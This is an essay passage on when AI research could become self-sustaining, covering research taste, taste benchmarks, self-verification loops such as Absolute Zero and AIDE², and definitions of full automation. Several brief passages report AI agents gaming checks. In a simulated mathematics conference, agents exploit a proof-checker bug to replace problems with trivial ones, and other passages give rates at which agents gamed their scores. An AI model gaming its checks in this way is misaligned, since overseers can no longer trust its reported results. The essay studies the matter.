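A final pretraining run is also hard to divide, because a poor choice of data at the start may not show up until weeks later, and ten parallel attempts would need ten times the compute. Small trials reduce the risk but can't remove it, because dozens of changes that work separately may interfere with one another in the full-size model.

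Other projects are hard to divide because later experiments depend on how researchers interpreted earlier ones. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, one agent gave up on its approaches too soon. Rerunning its experiments could have confirmed the results without revealing that mistake.

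## Research taste

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' trial ran hundreds of experiments but dropped promising ideas after weak tests. They lacked research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The AI Futures Project measures taste by the value a company gets from each experiment. If two teams run the same number of experiments on the same chips and one makes twice as much progress, that team has twice the taste.

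A researcher with good taste needs to both come up with ideas and judge which are worth testing. A language model can list a hundred possible experiments in minutes, but most of them won't be worth the computing time. *You can't skip exploration*, an online essay about research, compares the two abilities to those of a chef, who has to invent good recipes, and a food critic, who only has to recognise them.

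Intelligence is not enough either because, according to the essay, even the best reasoner would have to run experiments to learn what nobody yet knows. Reasoning helps to choose those experiments, but it builds on a feel for which kinds tend to be informative. People acquire that feel through experience in a particular field, and it can go out of date. AI changes so quickly that intuitions formed on last year's models may mislead.

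*TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure taste in language models, distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing what to study (such as the order of training documents), from tactical taste, which is choosing how to study it (such as which model sizes to test). Most of the evidence about AI concerns tactical taste.

### Why the choice of experiments might matter most

Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas, ten of which would work, and enough computing power to test ten. It would find one good idea on average if it chose at random, and all ten if it had perfect taste. Faster coding gets more ideas ready for testing, but the laboratory can still test only ten. Once coding takes little time and experiment compute is fixed, progress therefore depends mainly on which experiments the laboratory runs.

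For this reason, the AI Futures Project's forecasts include a separate stage for research taste. It begins with the automated coder and ends when an AI matches the best human researcher's taste. The stage is shorter if automated coding speeds up research a lot, if AI already has good taste at the start, or if its taste improves quickly. With Kokotajlo's settings from December 2025, AI would have the taste of a median AI company researcher by the time it made coding about ten times as fast.

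Research taste may not be a separate ability. METR published a simpler forecasting model in February 2026 that does not distinguish taste from software engineering. Writing a function and planning a research project could be small and large versions of the same kind of task, in which case taste would improve as AI learned to handle larger tasks. But some of the best coding models have done poorly at judging research proposals, which suggests that the two abilities can develop at different rates.

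### The taste-only singularity

The AI Futures Project's model connects taste to the feedback loop in three steps.

1. Research effort is experiment throughput multiplied by taste. Throughput depends on coding labour and experiment compute, neither of which can fully replace the other.
2. Research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, A, but each further gain is harder to find. As in Jones's equation, the growth rate of A is proportional to research effort × A^(−β).
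3. Higher efficiency produces more capable AI, which has better taste. Taste is proportional to A^m, where m is the percentage gain in taste from a 1% gain in efficiency.

If throughput stays fixed, so that only taste improves, these steps give

growth rate of A ∝ A^(m−β)

Progress speeds up if m is larger than β. The project calls this a taste-only singularity, because better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research faster than the last. The equation has the same form as the one for a fully automated laboratory, with m in place of λ. Efficiency gains let that laboratory run more AI researchers, while in the taste-only case the AI chooses better experiments but runs the same number.

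In the project's median case, m is about 0.25 and β about 0.32. A tenfold gain in efficiency then makes taste 1.8 times as good, but further gains become 2.1 times as hard to find, so progress slows to about 86% of its previous rate. Each doubling of taste takes 20% longer than the one before. But the uncertainty is large, and doublings got faster in 38% of the project's simulations. In 17%, they sped up at least as sharply as in AI 2027, where each took about 70% as long as the last.

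If improvements in research taste alone don't produce a singularity, progress in the model can still accelerate because the company keeps buying more compute, but that acceleration would not be self-sustaining.

The value of m was partly a guess. In 2025 the project had no direct measure of how quickly AI's research taste was improving, so it based m on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other skills, combined with an estimate of how much researchers differ in taste.

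### How far the human scale extends

The project assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about three standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. Each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. The model places AI on the same scale and moves it up by the same amount each time efficiency grows by a given factor. At nine standard deviations above the median, taste would be 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7, or about 50, times the median.

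When the project published the model, one objection was that nobody knows whether ideas 50 times as good exist. The project had asked 12 people about differences between human researchers, and their answers fitted roughly equal steps between the median and the top. But 12 opinions about people are weak evidence about an AI far above the human range. The project includes an upper limit on taste, but that limit is also uncertain. If the steps shrink soon after AI passes the best researchers, m will fall, and a taste-only singularity could end very soon after it begins.

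Another objection is that the model could greatly understate the influence of a company's best researchers if they decide what everyone else works on. The model averages taste across the company's researchers, and AI replaces the people it surpasses. In a company with 1,000 researchers, the best three would contribute only about 1% of the total. The project accepted that a different way of combining people's taste might be better, but had not had time to change it.

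If a few leaders matter that much, an AI with average taste would help less than the model implies, because the leaders would still determine most of the company's direction. An AI with better taste than the leaders could have a sudden and much larger effect.

### Measuring taste separately from coding

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how efficiently AI uses experiments on eight research problems. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 writes and runs the code. Human experts used the same coding agent. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip.

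The score is the computing time the best human attempt needs to reach a result, divided by the time the model needs to reach the same result. If the human attempt takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The best models' score has doubled about every three months since December 2025, whereas earlier doublings took 14 months.

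When Jaffe and Sherburn put the recent trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%. (The earlier figure of 38% came from Lifland's settings in December 2025.) The trend matters so much because, by a rough calculation, it raises m from below β to roughly three times β. The multiplier used to double with every 15.7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and now doubles with every 4.6, and Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points. Together, these figures give an m of about 0.29 on the old trend, close to the project's median, and about 0.98 on the new one.

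This would be strong evidence for a taste-only singularity if the recent trend continued and applied to research at AI companies. Jaffe and Sherburn call their calculation a naive extrapolation because it assumes both. The multiplier can also rise much faster than the models' scores. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of their final score in 10 hours and needs another 30 for the rest. A model that takes 40 hours to reach 90% of the expert's final score has a multiplier of 0.25. If its successor matches the expert's final score in 40 hours, the multiplier rises fourfold to 1, although the score is only 11% higher. The models' final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration.

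The problems also come with a clear score and a quick way to compute it. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and told the models only that a hidden score existed. The multipliers fell by about half, though four problems are too few to be sure of the effect. The models also handled uncertainty worse than the best experts. Those experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

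Some researchers argue that self-sustaining progress will need new ideas as well as good tuning. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. It found many new combinations and some modified methods, but no components that were absent from earlier research. The human submissions contained none either, so this doesn't show that the models are less inventive than the experts. Problems that people can work on for 40 hours with one chip may reward good combinations of known methods. People had also already chosen the problems, so the results provide very little evidence about strategic taste.

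### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested Claude's judgement on its researchers' real work. It collected 129 moments from sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem had taken a detour. Claude saw only the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether Claude's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

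Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision could have been better, so the improvement is more informative than either percentage. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time.

If Mythos Preview's results on the two sets were 64% and 20%, it would beat researchers overall only if more than two thirds of their decisions were detours, which seems unlikely for experienced staff. The result is better evidence that Claude could act as a second opinion when a researcher is going wrong, provided someone can tell when this is happening.

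Anthropic did not carry out the suggestions to see whether they worked. Claude may also judge answers from its own family of models too generously, although the low result on the second set suggests that it doesn't always prefer them. The comparisons cover the next step in a working session, so they don't show whether Claude could choose a research programme whose value becomes clear only after several months.

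### Judging ideas before and after the experiment

For an earlier study of complete research ideas, Si and colleagues built an AI system that generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. In a blind review, experts rated the AI ideas as more novel than human ones. For a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned AI or human ideas, and reviewers scored the completed work.

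The scores of the AI ideas fell much further, according to the figures in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

| Reviewers' score | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Expected or actual effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, reviewers gave the AI ideas 6.00 for effectiveness and the human ideas 4.83. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78, though the difference was not statistically significant when compared idea by idea. The reviewers had overestimated the AI ideas when they could only guess at the results, which is a problem for any test of taste that relies on first impressions.

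The models in these studies are now old, so the size of the gap may have changed. The experiments were also individual projects, and nobody checked whether the ideas led to better ones. An idea that fails can still be a good choice if it rules out an expensive direction, but reviewers of the finished paper may give little credit for that.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for the researchers. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as chance, despite their strength on coding and other practical tasks.

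The researchers agreed only 53% of the time at first. Baig and colleagues had them discuss the proposals in pairs, then kept only the cases in which a researcher was confident and clearly preferred one proposal. This made the answers more consistent but removed the difficult choices a laboratory has to make. A LessWrong reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and that the models had little opportunity to investigate.

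Nobody carried out these proposals, so the benchmark measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. *TastyBench* instead tested whether models could predict how quickly papers would gather citations. Models did badly, but citations are a poor measure of whether an idea would improve the next AI model, as *TastyBench* acknowledges.

### Predicting results

Another approach treats taste as the ability to predict how an experiment will turn out. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two ideas would perform better on a set of benchmarks. Standard models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than random guessing, even with access to related papers.

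Current models do much better on small machine-learning tasks. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja et al., 2026) collected 288 changes to existing programs and measured their effects. Five models saw the code and the proposed change, then predicted the new score. Opus 5.5 was right 82% of the time about whether a change would help or harm. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49), but it underestimated the largest effects.

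Even imperfect predictions can save a lot of computing time. Under a simple model in which the ideas' effects follow a normal distribution, picking the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest would achieve about 70% of the best idea's gain. A laboratory choosing at random from 100 ideas would need to test about 16 to expect the same gain. But accuracy varied widely between tasks, with an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictions can help decide which experiments to run but can't yet replace them.

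Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how well models predict scores, using 1,173 experiments from their research problems. The best models had closed about half the gap between the accuracy of simply repeating the previous score and the limit set by random variation. At the current rate, models would close 90% of the gap around October 2030. This progress is much slower than the three-month doublings in experimental efficiency, so better prediction probably explains only part of those gains.

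These tests give the model a fully described experiment that produces a result quickly. In a long research programme, most later experiments haven't been designed yet when the laboratory has to choose a line of work, and their value depends on earlier results. An AI could predict each result fairly well and still fail to see which line of work would make the most new research possible.

### Learning taste from records

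Much of this evidence supports the view that taste is an ordinary skill AI can learn from examples. Anthropic suggests that taste may be "just another AI capability" that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, gave models records of earlier experiments and asked them to rank new experiments. The 2,653 records had taken about 172,000 hours of chip time to produce. They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order is exactly right and 0 when it is unrelated to the real order. Across five research settings, records from the same setting raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77.

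In one of these settings, the weakest of 13 models did better with records than the strongest did without them. Records also helped far more than extra reasoning. Claude Opus 5's correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.65 when it reasoned as long as possible, but to 0.89 when it had records and reasoned only briefly. This agrees with the idea that taste comes more from experience than from intelligence. An AI company has a great advantage because every copy of its model can use the same records, while a human researcher has to learn much of what they contain over years.

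*Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) found something similar in management research. Eleven leading models barely beat chance at judging the quality of research pitches, but models trained on journals' publication decisions learned to do it. But this training teaches a model what journals accept, which may differ from what would prove most useful.

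In Wang and colleagues' study, records from other pretraining settings improved predictions only modestly, raising the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. All the pretraining records came from models with fewer than 200 million parameters, so it isn't clear how much such records would help with the largest models. The final result also improved less than the predictions did. When an agent could choose 24 experiments, records from the same setting increased its best improvement by 16%.

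Records of long research programmes are much harder to collect than records of small experiments. A small experiment in this collection took about 65 hours of chip time, but a company may need months and thousands of chips to learn whether a new pretraining approach works. By then its models and methods may have changed, making the lesson less useful. In one setting, even 34 records helped, but those experiments all started from the same model. Major research programmes differ far more from one another, so a few dozen past examples would probably teach an AI less about which one to choose next.

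### Running more experiments instead

A laboratory could also make up for poor taste by testing more ideas. If most progress in AI is incremental, as Anthropic argues, an AI with mediocre taste might still sustain self-improvement by working through many modest improvements.

Running more tests could plausibly make up for weaker research taste when each experiment needs little computing power, but the extra tests still use some. By Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, a researcher with half the taste needs twice as much computing time to reach the same result. Unless efficiency gains reduce the computing time per experiment enough, the company has to buy the extra time, which replaces taste with an outside input.

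An AI can also spend more time thinking before it uses the chips. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5 continue reasoning between experiments and found that it used computing time 1.38 times as efficiently, for 53% more total cost. The confidence interval was 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. In these runs the model searched more of the literature, predicted results in advance and decided what would make it stop an experiment. Such habits could make many small trials unnecessary, but they can't show early on whether a method works if its benefits appear only in a large model late in training.

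## Checking its own work and generating its own training signal

Some people think verification is the real threshold for self-sustaining improvement, because an AI with good research taste still has to find out whether its ideas worked. A system that could set itself problems, judge its answers and train on those judgements would no longer need people to write its training data, so it could keep learning after it had surpassed them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, argues that every self-improvement loop uses some signal in place of human judgement, and that the quality of that signal limits how much the system can improve.

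The training signal comes from a verifier, which is anything that decides whether an output is right. The rules of a game, a proof checker, a unit test and the measured training loss (a model's average error when predicting text) are all outside verifiers, because their results don't depend on the model's own judgment. A model can also judge itself, for instance by grading its own answers or checking how often its attempts agree. The survey ranks verifiers by reliability, from top to bottom in this table.

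| Verifier | How it decides | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Applies fixed logical rules to every step | Whether the theorem is the intended one, or worth proving |
| Running the code | Compares the program's behaviour with tests or a benchmark | Faults that no test covers |
| Trained judge | Another model, or the same one, scores the output | Whatever the judge doesn't understand |
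| The model's own confidence | Looks for high probability or agreement between attempts | Mistakes the model makes consistently |

The survey reports that loops with verifiers nearer the top have improved more, but describes this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

### Self-play with a reliable check

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, which usually finds a better move than its neural network's first guess. Training then brings the network's first guess closer to the search result, so later searches start from better guesses. The rules of the game determine who won, so AlphaZero never trains on a wrong result.

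Although no set of rules covers everything a language model does, a computer can check what a program does by running it. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) bases a self-play loop on this kind of check.

1. The model proposes a task. It sees a few of its earlier tasks and has to write something different, such as a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates, with the input 3, 1, 3, 2.
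2. Python runs the program and records the output, 1, 2, 3. If the program crashes, the task is thrown away. The correct answer therefore comes from the computer, not from the model.
3. The same model tries to solve the task. Here it sees the program and the input and has to predict the output. Other tasks ask it to find an input that produces a given output, or to write a program that fits given examples.
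4. Python checks the answer. A correct one earns 1 point, a wrong one loses half a point, and a badly formatted one loses a whole point.
5. The proposal earns a reward too. If the model always or never solves the task, the reward is zero, because there is little to learn from it. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus the success rate, so a task that the model solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75.
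6. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to propose more useful tasks and to solve them more often.

A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained this way gained an average of 15.2 points in mathematics, although its training tasks involved only code. Larger models gained more. Across mathematics and coding together, a 3-billion-parameter model improved by 5.7 points and a 14-billion-parameter model by 13.2.

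The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training. The models had already learned from human text and code in pretraining, and people chose the three kinds of task and the rewards. Running a program in Python also doesn't show whether it is worth reasoning about. Zhao and colleagues measured reasoning, not the ability to devise better training methods, so their result doesn't show that one run of the loop would make the next more productive.

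Even a correct check doesn't guarantee steady progress. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model's coding success rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, because training had become unstable. The model had not gamed the tests that determined its reward.

### When a model judges itself

A model can learn from its own judgement if it recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this margin the generation-verification gap, and measures it by having a model answer a question many times, keeping the answers the model rates highly, and comparing their accuracy with that of all the answers. If 50% of all answers are correct but 58% of the kept ones are, the gap is 8 points. Training on the kept answers can then bring the model's usual accuracy close to 58%.

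Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from a range of models. The smallest models had no positive gap on mathematics problems, so they could not improve themselves. Larger models closed more of the distance to a perfect score. But when a model trained repeatedly on the answers it had selected, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds, regardless of model size. The answers also became less varied.

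*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses majority voting as the verifier. The model answers each question several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the model answers each one five times. After each round of training, the model gives each answer as often as that answer would have won the vote before the round. At the start, it is right 60% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest.

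| Questions | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right (three quarters) | 60% | 68% | 81% | 95% | 100% |
| Usually wrong (one quarter) | 40% | 32% | 19% | 5% | 0% |
| All questions | 55% | 59% | 66% | 73% | 75% |

The improvement from 55% to 75% is real and uses no human answers. It stops once the five attempts always agree, because voting then adds nothing. By then the model has also become certain of its wrong answers. On the harder questions, 40% of attempts were right at first, and an outside verifier could have rewarded them, but after three rounds of voting only 5% are right.

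The models Song and colleagues tested are now old, and new problems or a better judge can reopen the gap. In their experiments, the gap grew when a more capable model did the judging and shrank when a more capable model gave the answers. To keep improving by judging its own answers, a model would therefore have to get better at judging as it gets better at answering. The two abilities may not improve together, because the same misunderstanding can produce a wrong answer and make that answer look right. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites evidence that rewards based on a model's confidence favour the mistakes it is most sure of.

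It also describes an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of change in the revisions fell by 55% over the experiment, and the revisions mostly reworded what was already there. A single outside check in the third round restored progress.

Training on unchecked model output can make a model worse, a process called model collapse. Suppose that one in every thousand documents the current model writes mentions a rare fact, and the next model trains on a thousand of them. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case the next model can't pass it on. Over several generations, unusual material disappears and errors accumulate. Research published in *Nature* in 2024 found this kind of loss in models trained repeatedly on their own output.

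A laboratory can partly answer this objection to self-improvement by mixing in human data and discarding output that fails a check. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that a model can also use extra computing time to improve its answers before its successor trains on them, much as AlphaZero learns from its searches. Nobody knows how much outside information such a training loop needs.

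### Loops that improve code

Some of the best-known self-improving systems change code but not the model that writes it. Google's AlphaEvolve has a language model propose changes to a program, scores every version automatically and builds on the best ones. It has sped up part of Gemini's training software, improved the scheduling of Google's data centres and simplified circuits in the company's AI chips. These gains did not make the model inside AlphaEvolve more capable, but they do make later models cheaper to train and run, which contributes indirectly to the self-improvement loop.

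The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own scaffolding, the code that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which changes its code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are not feasible for real AI agents, so the Darwin version tests each rewrite on benchmarks and keeps an archive of earlier versions to build on. It does not change the underlying model, and it still depends on human-made benchmarks.

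AIDE², a newer system from the company Weco AI, shows how much scaffolding alone can achieve. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent propose 99 rewrites of another agent's code over eight days. The second agent used Gemini 3 Flash throughout and had a fixed budget for each task, so a better score had to come from better code. It could see its scores on public tests while it worked, but the system kept a rewrite only if it improved the agent's score on hidden tests.

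Seven rewrites were kept, and they raised the average score from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the staff's agent on four benchmarks that had not been used to choose the rewrites, including one on weather forecasting. On a separate set of tasks, the rate at which agents gamed their scores fell from 55% to 32%, although nobody had selected the rewrites for honesty.

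This is good evidence that hidden tests can guide useful self-modification. It is much weaker evidence of a growing feedback loop, because the agent proposing the rewrites was built by Weco's staff and didn't change during the run. When Srikanth and colleagues had one of the improved agents propose rewrites instead, it also found improvements. But the results were too noisy to show whether it was better at finding them than the original agent, which is the comparison that matters for self-sustaining progress.

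A-Evolve-Training did change a model's weights, and in their survey Chen and colleagues consider it the closest published system to a closed loop. Over several weeks and without human help, it chose data and training methods for a 30-billion-parameter model, ran the training and decided what to keep. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87. Partway through, the system detected that its internal score kept rising while the outside score did not, and it began to treat suspiciously high internal scores as a warning. It needed the outside score to detect this, and people had set its goal.

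### Flawed and expensive checks

The more attempts an AI makes to pass a check, the more likely it is to find a flaw in it. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference at which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Formal logic did not prevent this because the bug was in the software around it. Other agents copied the trick. Some tried to warn the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

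A check can also become less useful as research gets harder, even if nobody exploits it. Suppose a test accepts every good idea and 1% of the useless ones. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are good, it accepts those and 9 useless ones, so 92% of the accepted proposals are good. If only one in 1,000 is good, it accepts that one and about 10 useless ones, so only 9% are good. As easy improvements run out, a laboratory needs more accurate tests just to maintain the quality of what it accepts.

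Repeating a test doesn't correct a systematic flaw, and it takes more time. Time is a particular problem in AI research. Python can check an Absolute Zero task almost instantly, and AIDE² needed about two hours for each rewrite. Training loss is also an objective measure, but finding out whether a new method lowers it in the largest models may take a full training run. If each of AIDE²'s 99 rewrites had required a two-month run, testing them one after another would have taken more than 16 years. Small trials are faster, and AI can learn to predict some results, but both are less reliable than a full run.

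Mathematics shows how much an easy, reliable check helps. In October 2026, OpenAI released *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* along with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

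A laboratory could use the Lean proofs as training data almost immediately, once someone had confirmed that the formal statements expressed the intended claims. People have to check the reasoning in the other manuscripts. If each one took a mathematician a week, a hundred would take one person about two years. The model can write papers much faster than people can check them, so checking limits the speed of this part of the loop.

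Most claims in AI research are more like the second group, though they are often harder to check. A proof checker can't establish that a training method will work in a larger model or that an experiment measured the right thing.

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, warn that evaluation may not keep up with improving AI. Developers need frequent, precise feedback on general ability, even when AI does things that people can no longer judge. Benchmarks are already becoming too easy faster than people can replace them. AI could help write new tests, but a large set of separate tasks may still fail to measure general ability. Scientific progress would be a broader test, but the results would arrive slowly and depend partly on luck. Genewein and colleagues consider this an open problem that could stall self-improvement.

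### The introspection threshold

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) starts from the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below some level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones. The paper suggests that self-improving AI has a similar threshold, introspection, which it defines as a system's ability to simulate its own operation and use the result to choose changes.

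The formal argument relies on Kleene's second recursion theorem, which implies that a program can obtain and use its own source code. Zhang and colleagues construct a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, scores the outcome and rewrites its code based on the score. The new version repeats the process. They conjecture that, within this formal model, recursive self-modification can continue only if the first program has this structure.

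Zhang and colleagues judge that current language models have only "quasi-introspection". The models can describe and sometimes predict their own behaviour, but there is no evidence that they have an adequate description of their own parameters or can change them at will. The researchers say this assessment doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem. They also have no numerical measure of the threshold, and a system that crossed it would not necessarily improve.

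The conjecture does little to settle when a laboratory's progress could become self-sustaining. The theory assumes that the program can score each new version, which is the hard part in practice. Zhang and colleagues prove that no general procedure can decide, for every possible change, whether it is an improvement. An AI doing research also doesn't need to simulate itself to build a better successor. It can alter the training data, train a new model and measure the result, much as human researchers do without understanding every parameter. Introspection could make those alterations less wasteful, but it isn't essential.

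### How much depends on verification

Self-sustaining acceleration requires more than a perfect verifier. AlphaZero had one and became superhuman at Go, but playing Go better did not help it design a better AlphaZero. Feedback strength rises only if what the AI learns improves later AI research.

A self-improvement loop needs a reliable source of information about what works, because otherwise there is no way to distinguish improvement from drift. Tests, measurements and a fixed staff of human reviewers can all provide this information in place of the AI itself, and none of them counts as a growing outside input. Human reviewers can become a bottleneck, though, as they have with AI-written code.

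Between these extremes, the better the verification, the stronger the loop. Burtsev's reproduction number, for example, counts only gains that survive testing. Suppose a laboratory with perfect checks would have a reproduction number of 1.5. If a third of the gain is false or is lost because good ideas fail a flawed test, the number falls to 1, and progress no longer accelerates by itself. Better checks could therefore raise a laboratory's number above 1 if it is already close, but would not be enough if it is far below.

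Verification would matter most if people stopped setting the goals. The survey by Chen and colleagues distinguishes bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, from open-ended self-improvement, in which it also changes the standard. Nearly all the research they reviewed is bounded, and even the autonomous research loops, such as A-Evolve-Training, worked towards goals that people had chosen.

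The first version of the survey called setting research directions and verification "the same bottleneck". The revised version accepts this only for judging proposed directions, which is a kind of verification. AI still does this badly. When twelve leading models assessed 1,099 research proposals, their assessments were consistently too optimistic. Setting directions also requires thinking of them, and noticing when a question that still produces good scores is no longer worth pursuing. Verification doesn't help with either, because it takes the question as given.

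Self-sustaining acceleration may not require this last ability. Algorithmic efficiency is a fixed, measurable goal, and a bounded loop could in principle keep improving it faster and faster while people decide what the models are for. None of the theoretical limits in the survey rules this out. But the measure would have to remain a good guide to research ability, and A-Evolve-Training's internal score stopped being a good guide within weeks.

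## Replacing the whole research staff

An AI may need coding skill, experimental skill, reliability, taste and good checks all at once, so some people set the threshold at AI that can do the work of a laboratory's entire research staff. Some definitions of this threshold require AI to match every researcher's abilities, while others depend only on how well research would continue without people. A laboratory could meet one kind of definition years before the other.

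### Definitions of full automation

Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, define full automation as having AI systems that can substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. The definition covers all remote research staff, from the newest engineer to the chief scientist, but excludes people who work on site installing chips and repairing cooling systems.

The AI Futures Project calls its version the superhuman AI researcher, an AI that can do all the coding, matches the best human researcher's research taste, and makes every human researcher obsolete. The project models only two skills, coding and taste, so it assumes that an AI good enough at both can also do the rest of the job.

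In a forecast from early 2026, Ajeya Cotra counted AI research as fully automated if firing all of the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%. She called that figure arbitrary. She later described three levels in a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

- *Adequacy:* AI can make some progress without people, however slowly.
- *Parity:* removing the AI would slow research more than removing all the people would.
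- *Supremacy:* research would go faster without people.

Farming has not reached adequacy, because every tractor would stand idle if nobody could work. Chess has passed supremacy, because a person paired with a computer can do no better than agree with all its moves. The losses from removing people and removing machines need not add to 100%, because each makes the other more productive. Cotra thinks farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, but they would fall by 100% without people.

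In the post, Cotra judged that AI had probably not yet reached adequacy at AI research. She expected that if AI agents replaced everyone at a laboratory, they would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she would not have been very surprised to learn that AI was already adequate, since no company would hand over its research to a barely adequate AI just to find out. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years later, and supremacy within another year.

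### When AI could continue alone but people still help

The definitions differ mostly on laboratories whose AI could continue the research alone but which progress faster with their human staff. The hypothetical laboratories in the table all make 100 units of progress a year when people and AI work together.

| Laboratory | AI alone | People alone | Loss without people | Loss without AI | Highest level reached |
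|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 40 | 95% | 60% | Adequacy |
| B | 50 | 10 | 50% | 90% | Parity |
| C | 80 | 10 | 20% | 90% | Parity |
| D | 105 | 10 | none (5% gain) | 90% | Supremacy |

A, B and C all fit the description, though their AI systems differ enormously. C and D also pass Cotra's earlier test, because they would lose less than 25% of their progress without people.

Whether C meets the other definitions depends on why its people still help. If they are better than the AI at choosing large experiments, the AI can't substitute for every research worker, and its research taste falls short of the best human's. C then fails both Eth and Davidson's definition and the AI Futures Project's. If the AI does every job as well as a person but the company can't run enough copies, its people still add useful labor. C then meets Eth and Davidson's definition, because the AI could substitute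 for any of its people. Its AI also has the skills the AI Futures Project requires, but its human researchers are not yet obsolete.

Human researchers would probably not remain useful as additional labour for long. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after full automation, a company could run far more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. A thousand people working beside 100,000 equally capable AI researchers would add only 1% to the labour.

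Anthropic does not appear to have reached parity. METR found that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, so removing the AI might cut it by about half, or somewhat more now that the easier improvements are gone. If Cotra is right that research would soon stop without people, people still matter more than the AI.

### Whether one human task can set the pace

One argument for treating full automation as the decisive threshold is that any task left to people will eventually limit how fast research can go. OpenAI expects that as automation of its own research advances, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and become important bottlenecks.

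Suppose AI can take over 95% of the original research work, and its speed rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, but a fixed number of people must do the remaining 5%. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, a fully automated laboratory would have a feedback strength of 2, and the laboratory that still depends on people would do much worse.

| Speed of the AI's part | Speed of the whole research cycle | Growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, compared with the start | Feedback strength |
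|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1x | 1x | 1.9 |
| 4x | 3.5x | 1.7x | 1.7 |
| 19x | 10x | 2.3x | 1.0 |
| 100x | 17x | 1.7x | 0.3 |

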